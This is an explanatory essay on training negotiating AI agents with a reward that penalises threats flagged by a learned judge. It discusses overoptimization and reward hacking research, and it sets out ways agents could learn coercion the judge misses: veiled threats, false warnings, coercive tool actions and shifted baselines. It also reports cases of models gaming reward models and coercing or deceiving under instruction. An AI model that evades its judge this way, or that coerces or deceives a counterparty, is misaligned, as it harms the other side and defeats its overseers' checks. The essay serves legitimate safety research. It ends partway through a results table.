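# Training negotiating AI agents against a learned judge of threats

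## Training negotiating agents against a judge of threats

AI agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can negotiate prices, contracts or meeting times for people and companies. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning: the agent attempts a task many times, and a learning algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If the score measures only how good a deal the agent obtained, training also rewards threats that bring better deals. One remedy is to subtract points for threats. People cannot read every practice negotiation, so a second model, the judge, would score the agent's conduct for coercion. The agent might then give up coercion, or it might learn forms of coercion that the judge misses.

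Developers have practical reasons to want restraint. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists extortion as one way powerful AI systems could fail to cooperate, and points out that carrying out a threat is wasteful because the threatener uses up resources to do the harm and risks retaliation or legal action. In a model of conflict from the same agenda, two sides dispute an asset worth d to each of them. If they fight, one side wins with probability p and each suffers losses worth c, so their expected values are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c, which total d − 2c. A lottery with the same odds would give them pd and (1 − p)d, without the losses from fighting. Clifton expects such losses to grow as the parties become more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic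 even among aligned agents, and its list of properties to evaluate includes "coerciveness", the ability to use coercion or threats of harm effectively.

Small tests already show this waste. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a meeting time for their users, and prompted one agent in each pair to coerce the other. The coercing agents won their preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, against 2.7 per cent for agents instructed to negotiate fairly. But up to 44.7 per cent of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users, and these breakdowns cancelled most of the gain. The 44.7 per cent is an upper bound because the coercion runs allowed fewer turns. The agents made threats because they were prompted to, so the test doesn't show whether training produces coercion.

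### Threats and offers

A judge needs some rule for telling a threat from hard bargaining. Suppose an agent is selling a used van for $9,200. "Pay $9,200 or I sell to the next bidder" is an ordinary offer, because a buyer who refuses is no worse off than before. "Pay $9,200 or I spend $100 on advertisements attacking your business" is a coercive threat, because a buyer who refuses also ends up with a damaged reputation. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threat of hostile advertisements as its running example.

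The comparison used here comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969), which set the framework for the modern debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. Whether a proposal makes someone worse off depends on what one compares it with, which Nozick called the baseline. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick had in mind both a statistical baseline, the course of events one would normally expect, and a moral baseline, the course of events that morality requires. For training, a coercive threat can be defined as a conditional proposal to make the other side worse off than a fair baseline unless it complies. An ordinary offer leaves the other side no worse off than that baseline if it refuses.

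The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out another mark of a threat in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): it commits the speaker to something the speaker would otherwise not want to do. The van's seller has good reason to sell to the next bidder whatever this buyer decides, but has no reason to pay for hostile advertisements except to make the threat work. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the book with showing game theorists how much depends on the ability to make such commitments. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum summary of the book, notes that a successful promise has to be carried out but a successful threat never does. If the buyer gives in, the seller keeps the $100. This is awkward for training, because an agent whose threats usually work will get a higher payoff from them and hardly ever have to pay for carrying them out.

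Nozick's full account of coercion also requires that the victim give in, partly because of the threat. A judge used in training can drop that condition, since the developer wants to discourage failed threats too. It is also hard to establish why a victim gave in. In tests where an agent sought approval from an overseer agent, Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences in approval messages that mentioned the threats or their costs, but none gave them as a reason for approving. The overseers may have found the arguments that accompanied the threats good enough, or those arguments may have let them concede without appearing to back down.

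### One training episode

An episode begins with a scenario. One agent plays the seller of the van, with private instructions to accept nothing below $6,000. The other plays a buyer who can pay up to $10,000. They exchange messages until they agree or run out of turns. A fixed model can play the buyer, or the model in training, called the policy, can play both parts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement for debates. In every batch, the policy argued some debates as one speaker and some as the other, and both sets updated the same model. For bargaining, the judge would have to score the two agents separately, so that the buyer is not penalized for the seller's threats.

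Once the talk ends, a program computes the payoff, U, which is the seller's share of the $4,000 between the two price limits. A sale at $8,000 gives U = 0.5, a sale at $9,200 gives U = 0.8, and no sale gives zero. Researchers already use this kind of reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter buyer that learned from the economic results of its deals. Against a seller prompted to intimidate it with threats and harsh language, the buyer averaged a reward of 0.499, compared with −0.158 before training. This result measures how well the buyer holds out against threats, but doesn't show whether it learned to make any.

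The judge then reads the transcript and gives the seller's conduct a score, J, from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (plainly coercive). The combined reward is

R = U − λJ

where λ, the penalty weight, is a number the developer chooses. It fixes how much payoff the agent must lose for a given amount of apparent coercion. With λ = 0.5 and some invented scores, three negotiations might come out like this:

| What the seller's agent did | U | J | R |
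|---|---|---|---|
| Reached $8,000 by ordinary haggling | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Reached $9,200 by an open threat | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Reached $9,200 by a hint the judge barely registered | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The open threat earns less than haggling when the penalty weight λ is above about 0.35. The hint is undetected coercion, because the judge scores it as acceptable but the gold standard, a better measure not used in training, would count it as coercive. The hint earns more than haggling unless λ is above 6. At that weight, a blameless negotiation that the judge scored at 0.2 would lose 1.2 points, more than the best possible deal is worth. In this example, improving the judge would therefore work better than increasing the penalty.

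In the last step, the learning algorithm updates the policy. Typically it compares many transcripts of the same scenario and makes the messages in the better-rewarded ones more probable and those in the others less probable. The update uses only the number R, so any reason the judge wrote for its score has no effect. The judge can stay the same throughout training, as it did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. That judge was also weaker than the policy. It solved about 66 per cent of the debated problems on its own, and the policy quickly passed that level. The experimenters also tracked the accuracy of the answers but kept it out of the reward, as they should with a gold standard.

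Developers often add a KL penalty, which is based on how far the trained policy has moved from the model it started as. The KL divergence is the average, over messages the policy writes, of the logarithm of each message's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the original model. Training then aims for a high average of R minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would have written a certain message once in a thousand times and the policy now writes it half the time, the ratio is 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2, so β times 6.2 is subtracted from the reward whenever the policy writes that message. The penalty discourages gibberish and sudden changes of character. However, it limits only the distance from the original model, and a model that could already hint at harm before training may not have to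 move far to do so more often.

### Building the judge

Developers can make a judge by training a classifier on labelled examples. People, or a stronger model, label transcripts as threatening or acceptable, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. Developers then measure how often it errs on labelled transcripts left out of training.

The alternative is to give an existing language model a written rubric. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a prompt for judges of reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. The prompt contains a general description of the behaviour, a paragraph on how the particular task is scored, a list of things to look for, a scale from 0 to 10 with descriptions of its points, and a slot for the text to be judged. The experimenters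 turned scores into verdicts by choosing a cut-off that gave a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, meaning that the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable cases. They set a separate cut-off for each judge and task because different judges used different parts of the scale.

A judge of threats would need its own list of what to look for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a definition that could serve as a draft. It covers explicit threats, conditionals such as "do X or...", use of leverage over the user, and veiled menace such as "it would be a shame if...". It excludes warnings about outside risks in the user's own interest, calm refusals, and rudeness without menace. However, the definition concerns how a chatbot treats its user, and negotiators often say "do X or..." innocently.

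Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, used a language-model judge to label negotiations in a game where two agents divide shared resources. One label was for threatening language, which the judge flagged in 68 of 2,880 rounds, or 2.4 per cent. The researchers compared the judge's labels with human ones on 40 rounds. Agreement was about 0.40 or better for every label except one unrelated to threats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They treat the labels as exploratory, which seems right for threats especially, because 40 rounds picked at random would contain only about one flagged for threatening language. Nobody trained an agent on these labels, and using them as a reward would depend on their accuracy much more than an exploratory analysis does.

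More human labels would help but would not remove every error, because some proposals have no agreed classification. For example, a supplier who has sold a part for $100 for years might write, "Sign a two-year contract or the price goes up to $130." This is a threat if the baseline is the normal course of events, because a customer who refuses ends up worse off. But if the baseline is what morality requires, it is an offer, because the supplier probably owes nobody the old price. Kiener reports that Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The customer prefers the old price, so under this rule the message is a threat. According to an ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed about such cases and held that a merchant who raises prices is merely making a poorer offer.

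Two careful annotators could therefore give the supplier's message opposite labels, and a classifier would learn some mixture of their views. Adding "fair baseline" to the instructions wouldn't resolve this, because annotators could still disagree about whether the old price was part of fair dealing. That may depend on the supplier's costs or on how easily the customer could buy elsewhere, and the transcript may mention neither.

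Actions can be just as ambiguous as words, but a judge would still have to score them. In Smith and colleagues' code-review tests, Anthropic's Claude models almost never voiced a threat, but in some runs they used a tool to log the review as a "release blocker", which could put pressure on the reviewer. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is "at most ambiguously coercive".

### What the training might produce

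There are three positions on training negotiators on R. The first is that the agents would learn coercion the judge does not recognise, because the judge's score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and hard training on a proxy can keep raising its score after the real goal has begun to suffer. The second is that the penalty can teach restraint, because a judge that catches most threats may make honest bargaining easier to learn than disguised threats. The third is that developers should keep the judge out of the reward and use it as an independent check, and should base any penalty in training on how an agent's conduct affects the other side's payoff.

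As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested these positions directly by training negotiating agents against a threat classifier and then using a better measure to check how coercive they were. Evaluations of coercion between AI agents are themselves new. Smith and colleagues believe theirs, from November 2026, is the first to treat coercion as a capability of its own, and they prompted their agents instead of training them. They also cite a forthcoming study by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers, which should help to show how good a judge could be, but not what training against one would do. The closest evidence on the effects of such training comes from models trained against detectors of deception and reward hacking, and from negotiators trained on payoff alone. Applying that evidence to threats assumes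 that coercion responds to training in much the same way as those other behaviours.

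## The case that agents will learn coercion the judge misses

The first position rests on overoptimization, the tendency of a proxy to fail when a model is trained hard against it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers had often seen this effect in language models, but measuring it carefully would have taken a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model, a language model that outputs a score for the quality of a response. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they treated its scores as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict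 those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers could then optimize a policy against a proxy and check the gold score at any point, at almost no expense.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, but the policy doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm updates the policy after every batch. Both methods can be compared by their KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

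Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and count the gold score from zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much the gold score gains as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β measures how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain.

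With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score rises to about 1.36 when log d reaches 1, near d = 2.7. It then falls, returning to zero when log d reaches 2, near d = 7.4. A policy trained any further is worse than an untrained one. The proxy score keeps climbing throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see nothing wrong. A better proxy delays the decline. If β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about d = 20.

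The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

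Several of the findings bear on how a developer might protect a judge:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, with α almost unchanged, so they tolerated more training before the gold score peaked.
- More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence and ended up with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.
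- A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not give a better gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of more labels by repeating the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the gold score can rise only in proportion to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. The best gold scores measured at each M fitted this well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. The paper tested best-of-n and a mathematical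 idealization of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. If the law holds for judges of threats, buying more labels is a slow way to make a judge safe to train against.

Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score eventually falls. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises by exactly half as much. But it still never falls. For that to happen, the proxy's errors have to be systematic. They think the main cause is that the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no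 longer do. For instance, longer answers may usually be better, until a policy starts writing very long ones.

The danger comes from a judge of threats that is consistently wrong about a recognisable kind of coercion, whereas scattered mistakes would waste some training effort.

### From reward models to threats

Applied to the seller of the van, the argument has four steps.

1. Coercion pays. In the worked example, a successful threat raised the payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, and the agent kept the gain when the judge didn't notice.

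2. The judge has blind spots. Recognising manipulation from text alone is hard. The developers of an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbots, described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), tried to build a classifier for manipulative tactics and got agreement below 0.11, which is close to chance. A judge can also look better in testing than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge of software analyses matched human labels exactly in 80 per cent of cases on the small set used to tune it, but in only 51.9 per cent on the full set.

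3. Training samples some of the blind spots. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of veiled threats, so the original policy will produce one now and then. A long training run generates many thousands of negotiations, and a few of them may contain coercion that the judge scores as acceptable.

4. Reward reinforces what training finds. Suppose the algorithm compares eight negotiations of the same scenario, seven of which end in ordinary haggling with a reward of 0.475, and one of which contains a hint that earns 0.75. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation. The hint then scores √7, or about 2.6, and the algorithm makes it more probable. The score would also be 2.6 if the hint had earned only 0.48, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the advantage. In practice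 the seven ordinary results would differ from one another, which would dilute a small advantage.

None of these steps requires the agent to want to deceive the judge or to have any representation of it. The agent only has to try different things, some of which score better than others, so the argument is harder to dismiss than a prediction of deliberate scheming. Gao and colleagues did not study deliberate manipulation of a proxy because their models were not capable enough for it, and they caution that their formulas may stop holding once models are. Current models are far more capable than the GPT-3 series they used, so their results could understate the problem.

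The last step doesn't fully support the prediction, however, because a hint that worked in one practice negotiation might stay tied to that scenario and never appear with real customers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which effects of a flawed judge carry over to new cases. In 814 training runs, the researchers taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", often with another language model judging the answers. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a particular question, the trained model memorised that answer, and only about 9 per cent of the effect reached new questions. But a judge's tendency to reject correct answers to one kind of question did carry over. One set of 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, all of which the model could already answer. When the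 researchers made the reward reject four of those twelve correct answers, one of the models refused 85 per cent of the new questions about former-state capitals that it could answer, compared with 31 per cent when they rejected none.

These results come from a judge that was too strict about one kind of question, whereas a judge that misses veiled threats is too lenient about one kind of message. In a closer parallel from the same experiments, a reward that favoured long answers led the policy to give longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance explain that form carries over because it doesn't depend on the question. A veiled threat is largely a matter of form, since the same sort of hint can work in a sale, a contract or a dispute over a deadline. On this evidence, occasional misjudged sentences would do little lasting harm, but a judge that is reliably lenient towards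 one style of threat could teach the agent to use that style everywhere.

### Why threats would become veiled

People often veil their threats too, and their reasons for doing so help predict what a judge would miss. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) give the familiar example of a visitor who admires a shop and remarks that it would be a pity if something happened to it. A veiled threat is an inefficient way to communicate, because the owner might not understand it. Pinker and his colleagues argue that veiling makes sense when some listeners would comply with a threat and others would punish it.

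Their model is about bribing a traffic officer. A driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest, and can say nothing, offer a bribe openly, or hint at one. Suppose the bribe is $50, a ticket costs $200, an arrest costs $2,000, and half the officers are honest. (Only the $50 comes from their example.) Saying nothing costs the driver $200. An open bribe costs $50 with a corrupt officer and $2,000 with an honest one, or $1,025 on average. A hint costs $50 with a corrupt officer, who accepts the bribe, and $200 with an honest one, who understands the hint but can't prove anything and writes the ticket. Hinting therefore costs $125 on average, the least of the three.

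The result depends on honest and dishonest officers reacting at different levels of directness. Honest officers hold back because they want to avoid failed arrests, and innocent drivers sometimes say the same things as dishonest ones. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer responded in the same way, in direct proportion to how explicit the driver was, a hint would never be the best choice, and the driver should either say nothing or make the offer openly.

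In negotiation training, the buyer and the judge fill the two roles, but both read the same message. Veiled threats work if the buyer gives in to less direct wording than the judge objects to. A developer has a reason to set the judge's threshold high, because honest negotiators also write sentences such as "I'd hate for this to drag on", and a judge that penalized all of them would leave agents with nothing to gain from ordinary bargaining. A threshold chosen to keep false positives at 5 per cent makes the judge let veiled threats pass, roughly as the risk of a failed arrest makes the officer let a veiled offer pass.

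But the parallel also shows how a judge could succeed. Suppose a message has directness x, between 0 and 1, the buyer gives in with probability x, and the judge's score J also equals x. The seller's expected reward is then 0.5 + 0.3x − λx, where 0.5 is the payoff without a threat and λ is the penalty weight. If λ is 0.5, every increase in x loses more than it gains, so the seller does best with no threat. Veiling a threat doesn't help, because it weakens the effect on the buyer as much as it lowers the judge's score. To achieve this, the judge only has to be about as good as the buyer at recognizing veiled threats, and to give a graded score instead of penalizing only clear-cut cases. That is a real possibility when the judge and the buyer are similar language models.

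The buyer may still have information that the judge lacks. Pinker and colleagues point out that indirect speech can be interpreted only in context, while an explicit statement means much the same to anyone who overhears it. A judge given one transcript is in the same position as someone overhearing a conversation, because the transcript may not show the parties' earlier dealings or what the seller can do to the buyer. The rest of their theory applies less well here, because it explains veiled speech by embarrassment and the wish to preserve relationships, and a training reward contains neither. Their paper is also theoretical, and it proposes predictions without testing them.

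Undetected coercion could take several general forms, only some of which depend on wording:

- A veiled threat leaves the harm or the condition unstated and relies on the other side to work it out.
- A false warning presents harm that the agent would cause as a risk outside its control. A rubric that exempts honest warnings would have to tell the two apart, and the transcript may not show who controls the risk.
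- A coercive act imposes a cost through a tool, without any threatening message. Smith and colleagues gave their agents tools whose effects reached the other agent as system alerts. A judge that read only the messages would miss this pressure completely.
- A shifted baseline makes a threat resemble an ordinary offer. The agent first makes the other side's position worse, then proposes to restore it at a price.
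- Pressure spread over several negotiations may look harmless in each one.

Most of the models that coerced in Smith and colleagues' tests made explicit threats, including threats to harm a named person. The tests did not penalize explicit threats, so this result fits the idea that speakers veil their threats when someone might punish open ones. The support is weak because the models were told to coerce and might have been just as explicit under a penalty.

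### Newer evidence on learned and surface rewards

Under current training methods, a score can quickly stop reflecting what it should measure. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 7.2 per cent. This was almost entirely because the share of responses with a correctly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent.

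The cause may simply be truncation. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, the reward favoured length, and responses grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which probably cut many answers off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned preference for not committing to an answer, and they ran the training only once. Their reward also had no measure of correctness, which makes it far cruder than any serious judge of threats. Their result on monitoring is more useful. The separate score they designed to reveal when responses merely looked lawyerly depended mainly on length, as the training reward partly did. After training, it was near its maximum for almost every response and no longer differed between right and wrong answers. A gold standard for coercion would fail in the same way if it relied on the same cues as the judge.

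A study that used a learned reward offers a closer comparison. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, using only these scores as the reward. With one reward model, Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4 per cent of the problems. To see what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so 43 per cent of the improvement in score came from style.

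The other reward model, from the Qwen family, checked each solution for its first mistake. Within 100 training steps, the policy was earning a perfect score by writing a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mathematics, so there was no mistake to detect.

This result is worrying because the Qwen model had done best in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues had searched mathematically for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, while a larger Skywork model's scores rose only slightly and the Qwen model's fell. Reinforcement learning then defeated the Qwen model almost at once in a different way. A developer who found that a judge withstood one kind of attack would therefore have learned little about what weaknesses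 training might expose.

These experiments have an important limitation as evidence about threats, though. The small policy could solve almost none of the competition problems when it started, so it could hardly improve honestly, whereas a seller that can already haggle has an honest way to earn reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider literature and offers a general explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. An evaluator has to compress something complicated, such as whether conduct was fair, into a score. Different kinds of behaviour then receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest or most profitable. In the example of the van, a polite refusal to lower the price and a carefully worded hint might both get J = 0.1. The agent then has a reason to prefer the hint, because it has the higher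 payoff and the same judge score.

The survey also reports that evaluators which reason before giving a score did better on validation tests than those which didn't, but that this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when they served as the reward in training. A judge that reasons first therefore isn't necessarily safer to train against. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing compressed rewards, but the evidence doesn't show that it is inevitable. A survey of reward hacking collects cases in which it happened, and Gao and colleagues calculated that optimizing a proxy with purely random errors need never make the gold score fall. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for a judge's blind spots, but how much damage they do depends on the judge and the task.

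### How well the argument carries over

In most of this work, the proxy was the entire reward. In R = U − λJ, the judge supplies only J, and a program calculates the payoff U exactly. This removes some of the strangest failures, such as the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw with the Qwen model. A seller who wrote a single empty sentence would escape the penalty but sell nothing and earn zero, so that behavior would not be rewarded.

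The judge's score, J, also can't go below zero. Ordinary haggling in the example already scores 0.05, so with λ = 0.5 an agent that haggles honestly could gain at most another 0.025 by looking more innocent. Training would therefore put little pressure on the agent to produce ever more extreme text to lower J, so the formulas of Gao and colleagues shouldn't be used to predict how much training a negotiator could take before it went wrong.

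Once the judge's score is near its floor, however, the payoff still rewards better deals, and the agent incurs no extra penalty for getting them by any method that leaves J unchanged. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) borrows the economists' term "rent" for reward that the proxy gives and the gold standard doesn't support. In the van example, the hint that the judge scored at 0.1 earned 0.75. If the gold standard scored it at 0.9, like the open threat, it would have earned 0.35, so the rent is 0.4, much more than the 0.025 the agent could gain by looking more innocent. The pressure towards undetected coercion therefore comes mainly from U, and the judge's errors determine which forms of coercion the agent learns.

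Combining the payoff and the penalty in one reward also makes the problem harder to see. With a lower penalty weight of 0.3, honest haggling earns 0.485 and the hint earns 0.53, even when the gold standard scores the hint correctly. The combined gold reward would then rise as the agent became more coercive, because better deals would outweigh the correct penalty. A developer waiting for the gold score to fall, as it did in 2022, might never see it fall, so the gold standard has to measure coercion separately from the payoff.

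Raising λ is a poor remedy, as the worked example showed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports an experiment in simulated rule systems where a policy earned points for gains and lost points for penalties. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. They conclude that as long as some reward is available within the rules, the search keeps adapting towards loopholes that satisfy the changed constraints. Those policies exploited rules, not a learned judge, but an agent penalised only for what the judge flags can similarly avoid the penalty by using coercion the judge misses.

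A more basic objection is that coercion may not benefit the seller. In the simple training episode, the buyer's payoff depends only on the price. If the seller threatens to run hostile advertisements and then runs them, the buyer's reward doesn't change. A buyer trained alongside the seller should therefore learn to ignore such threats, and the seller would then gain nothing by making them. A fixed buyer is more vulnerable, since it can't learn from experience and may give in because people often do. The incentive would also return in scenarios where the seller can carry out threats that lower the buyer's score. Whether negotiators trained only for payoff become more coercive is a separate empirical question.

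Other tactics may also work better than threats. When Smith and colleagues instructed agents to influence an overseer, deception raised the approval rate by an average of 31.2 percentage points, and coercion by only 5.7. In their scheduling negotiations, deception raised the agent's average result by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while coercion gained little overall. These agents were following prompts, and training might make them better at coercion. Still, an agent trained against a judge of threats might start lying about rival buyers long before it learned subtle intimidation. That would be bad for the other side, but it would be undetected coercion only if the lie was used to threaten harm.

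The third step is probably the weakest, because training can reinforce only what the policy tries. If the original model produces a certain kind of undetected threat once in 10,000 negotiations, a training run of 8,000 negotiations has about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. If it does so once in a million, the chance is below 1 per cent. One success may not be enough for the policy to learn the threat, since later updates can undo its effect.

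Veiling a threat may also be harder than making one openly. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), open-source models told to steer a customer towards a goal did so in 54.1 per cent of their replies. When they were also told to hide the goal, the figure dropped to 26.2 per cent. Some of this drop might come from hidden steering that the labelling missed, but it suggests that hiding a goal makes steering harder. The models still steered the customer in about a quarter of their replies, far above the one in a million that would make a blind spot safe.

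How much a rare behaviour grows also depends on the KL penalty. *CriticHack* (2026), on robots trained with visual rewards, uses a known result about the best possible policy under such a penalty. This policy multiplies each behaviour's original probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the hint starts at one in 10,000 and everything else is ordinary haggling, so that the hint's advantage in reward is 0.275. With a penalty of strength 0.05, the best possible policy hints in about 2.4 per cent of negotiations. Reducing the strength to 0.02 raises that to about 99 per cent.

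The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and a real run may stop well short of it or never sample the hint. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how often the original model already makes threats that the judge misses, by generating many negotiations and checking them for coercion by the gold standard. If such threats appear once in a few hundred negotiations, the developer can't rely on training never to sample them.

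## The case that a penalty from a judge can teach restraint

Training may well sample some threats that the judge misses, but the agent won't necessarily learn to make them, because what it learns depends on how well threats score on average. In the van example, a caught threat scores 0.35, a missed one 0.75 and honest haggling 0.475. If the agent can't tell beforehand which threats the judge will miss, threatening scores worse on average than honest haggling once the judge catches more than about 69 per cent of threats. The judge could therefore miss three in ten threats and still teach the agent to haggle honestly.

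Agents also start training already inclined towards honest bargaining, since language models can haggle and Yao and colleagues' judge rarely flagged their language as threatening. Each time the judge penalises an open threat, the agent becomes less likely to send similar messages, so it may give up threats before it has tried enough veiled ones to learn which work. Yue and Vance found that a judge's consistent mistakes carry over to new cases. Consistent and correct penalties could carry over too, and the agent might then avoid threats even in negotiations unlike any it had practised.

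All of this assumes that the agent doesn't learn which threats escape. Experiments on lies give some idea of when that assumption holds.

### Penalizing what the listener comes to believe

The closest published experiment trained a seller to deceive less. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had one language model talk to another in four tasks:

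- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and whether there is a garage, a basement and a backyard.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on five supposed ways to gain energy, some of which don't work.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate part or all of a $2 bonus. Some of the facts are unflattering, such as the charity's high administrative costs.
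- In Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game, two agents divide three books, two hats and a ball. Each knows only how much it values the items itself, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

They scored the speaker by belief misalignment, which measures how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are at the end than at the start. A language model reads the dialogue and estimates whether the listener believes each fact, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let φ be the list of correct values, b₀ the listener's beliefs at the start, and bₙ the beliefs after the speaker's n messages. The score is

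M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

where ‖ ‖ adds up the differences, and so counts the listener's wrong beliefs. In one of their examples, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features when it has only three, which makes two wrong beliefs. After three updates the seller has corrected both, so M = (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A positive score means that the listener ended up more misinformed than before.

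Belief misalignment can catch deception that contains no false sentence. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The agent scored zero on two measures of deceptive statements but 0.6 on belief misalignment, because the customer came to believe that the laptop had a touchscreen, a long battery life and a light case, when it had none of these. If training pushes deception into hints, a hint that works will still change the listener's beliefs, so this measure will still detect it.

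Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the next best measure and between 0.584 and 0.672 for three measures that judge the speaker's statements one by one. With so few dialogues, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over the next best measure is uncertain. It is somewhat clearer that tracking the listener's beliefs works better than judging statements one by one.

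Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play the seller in the house task, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogue, and tested it on 2,400 others. They used the bargaining game only to measure deception. They compared several training methods, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

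| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model without this training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

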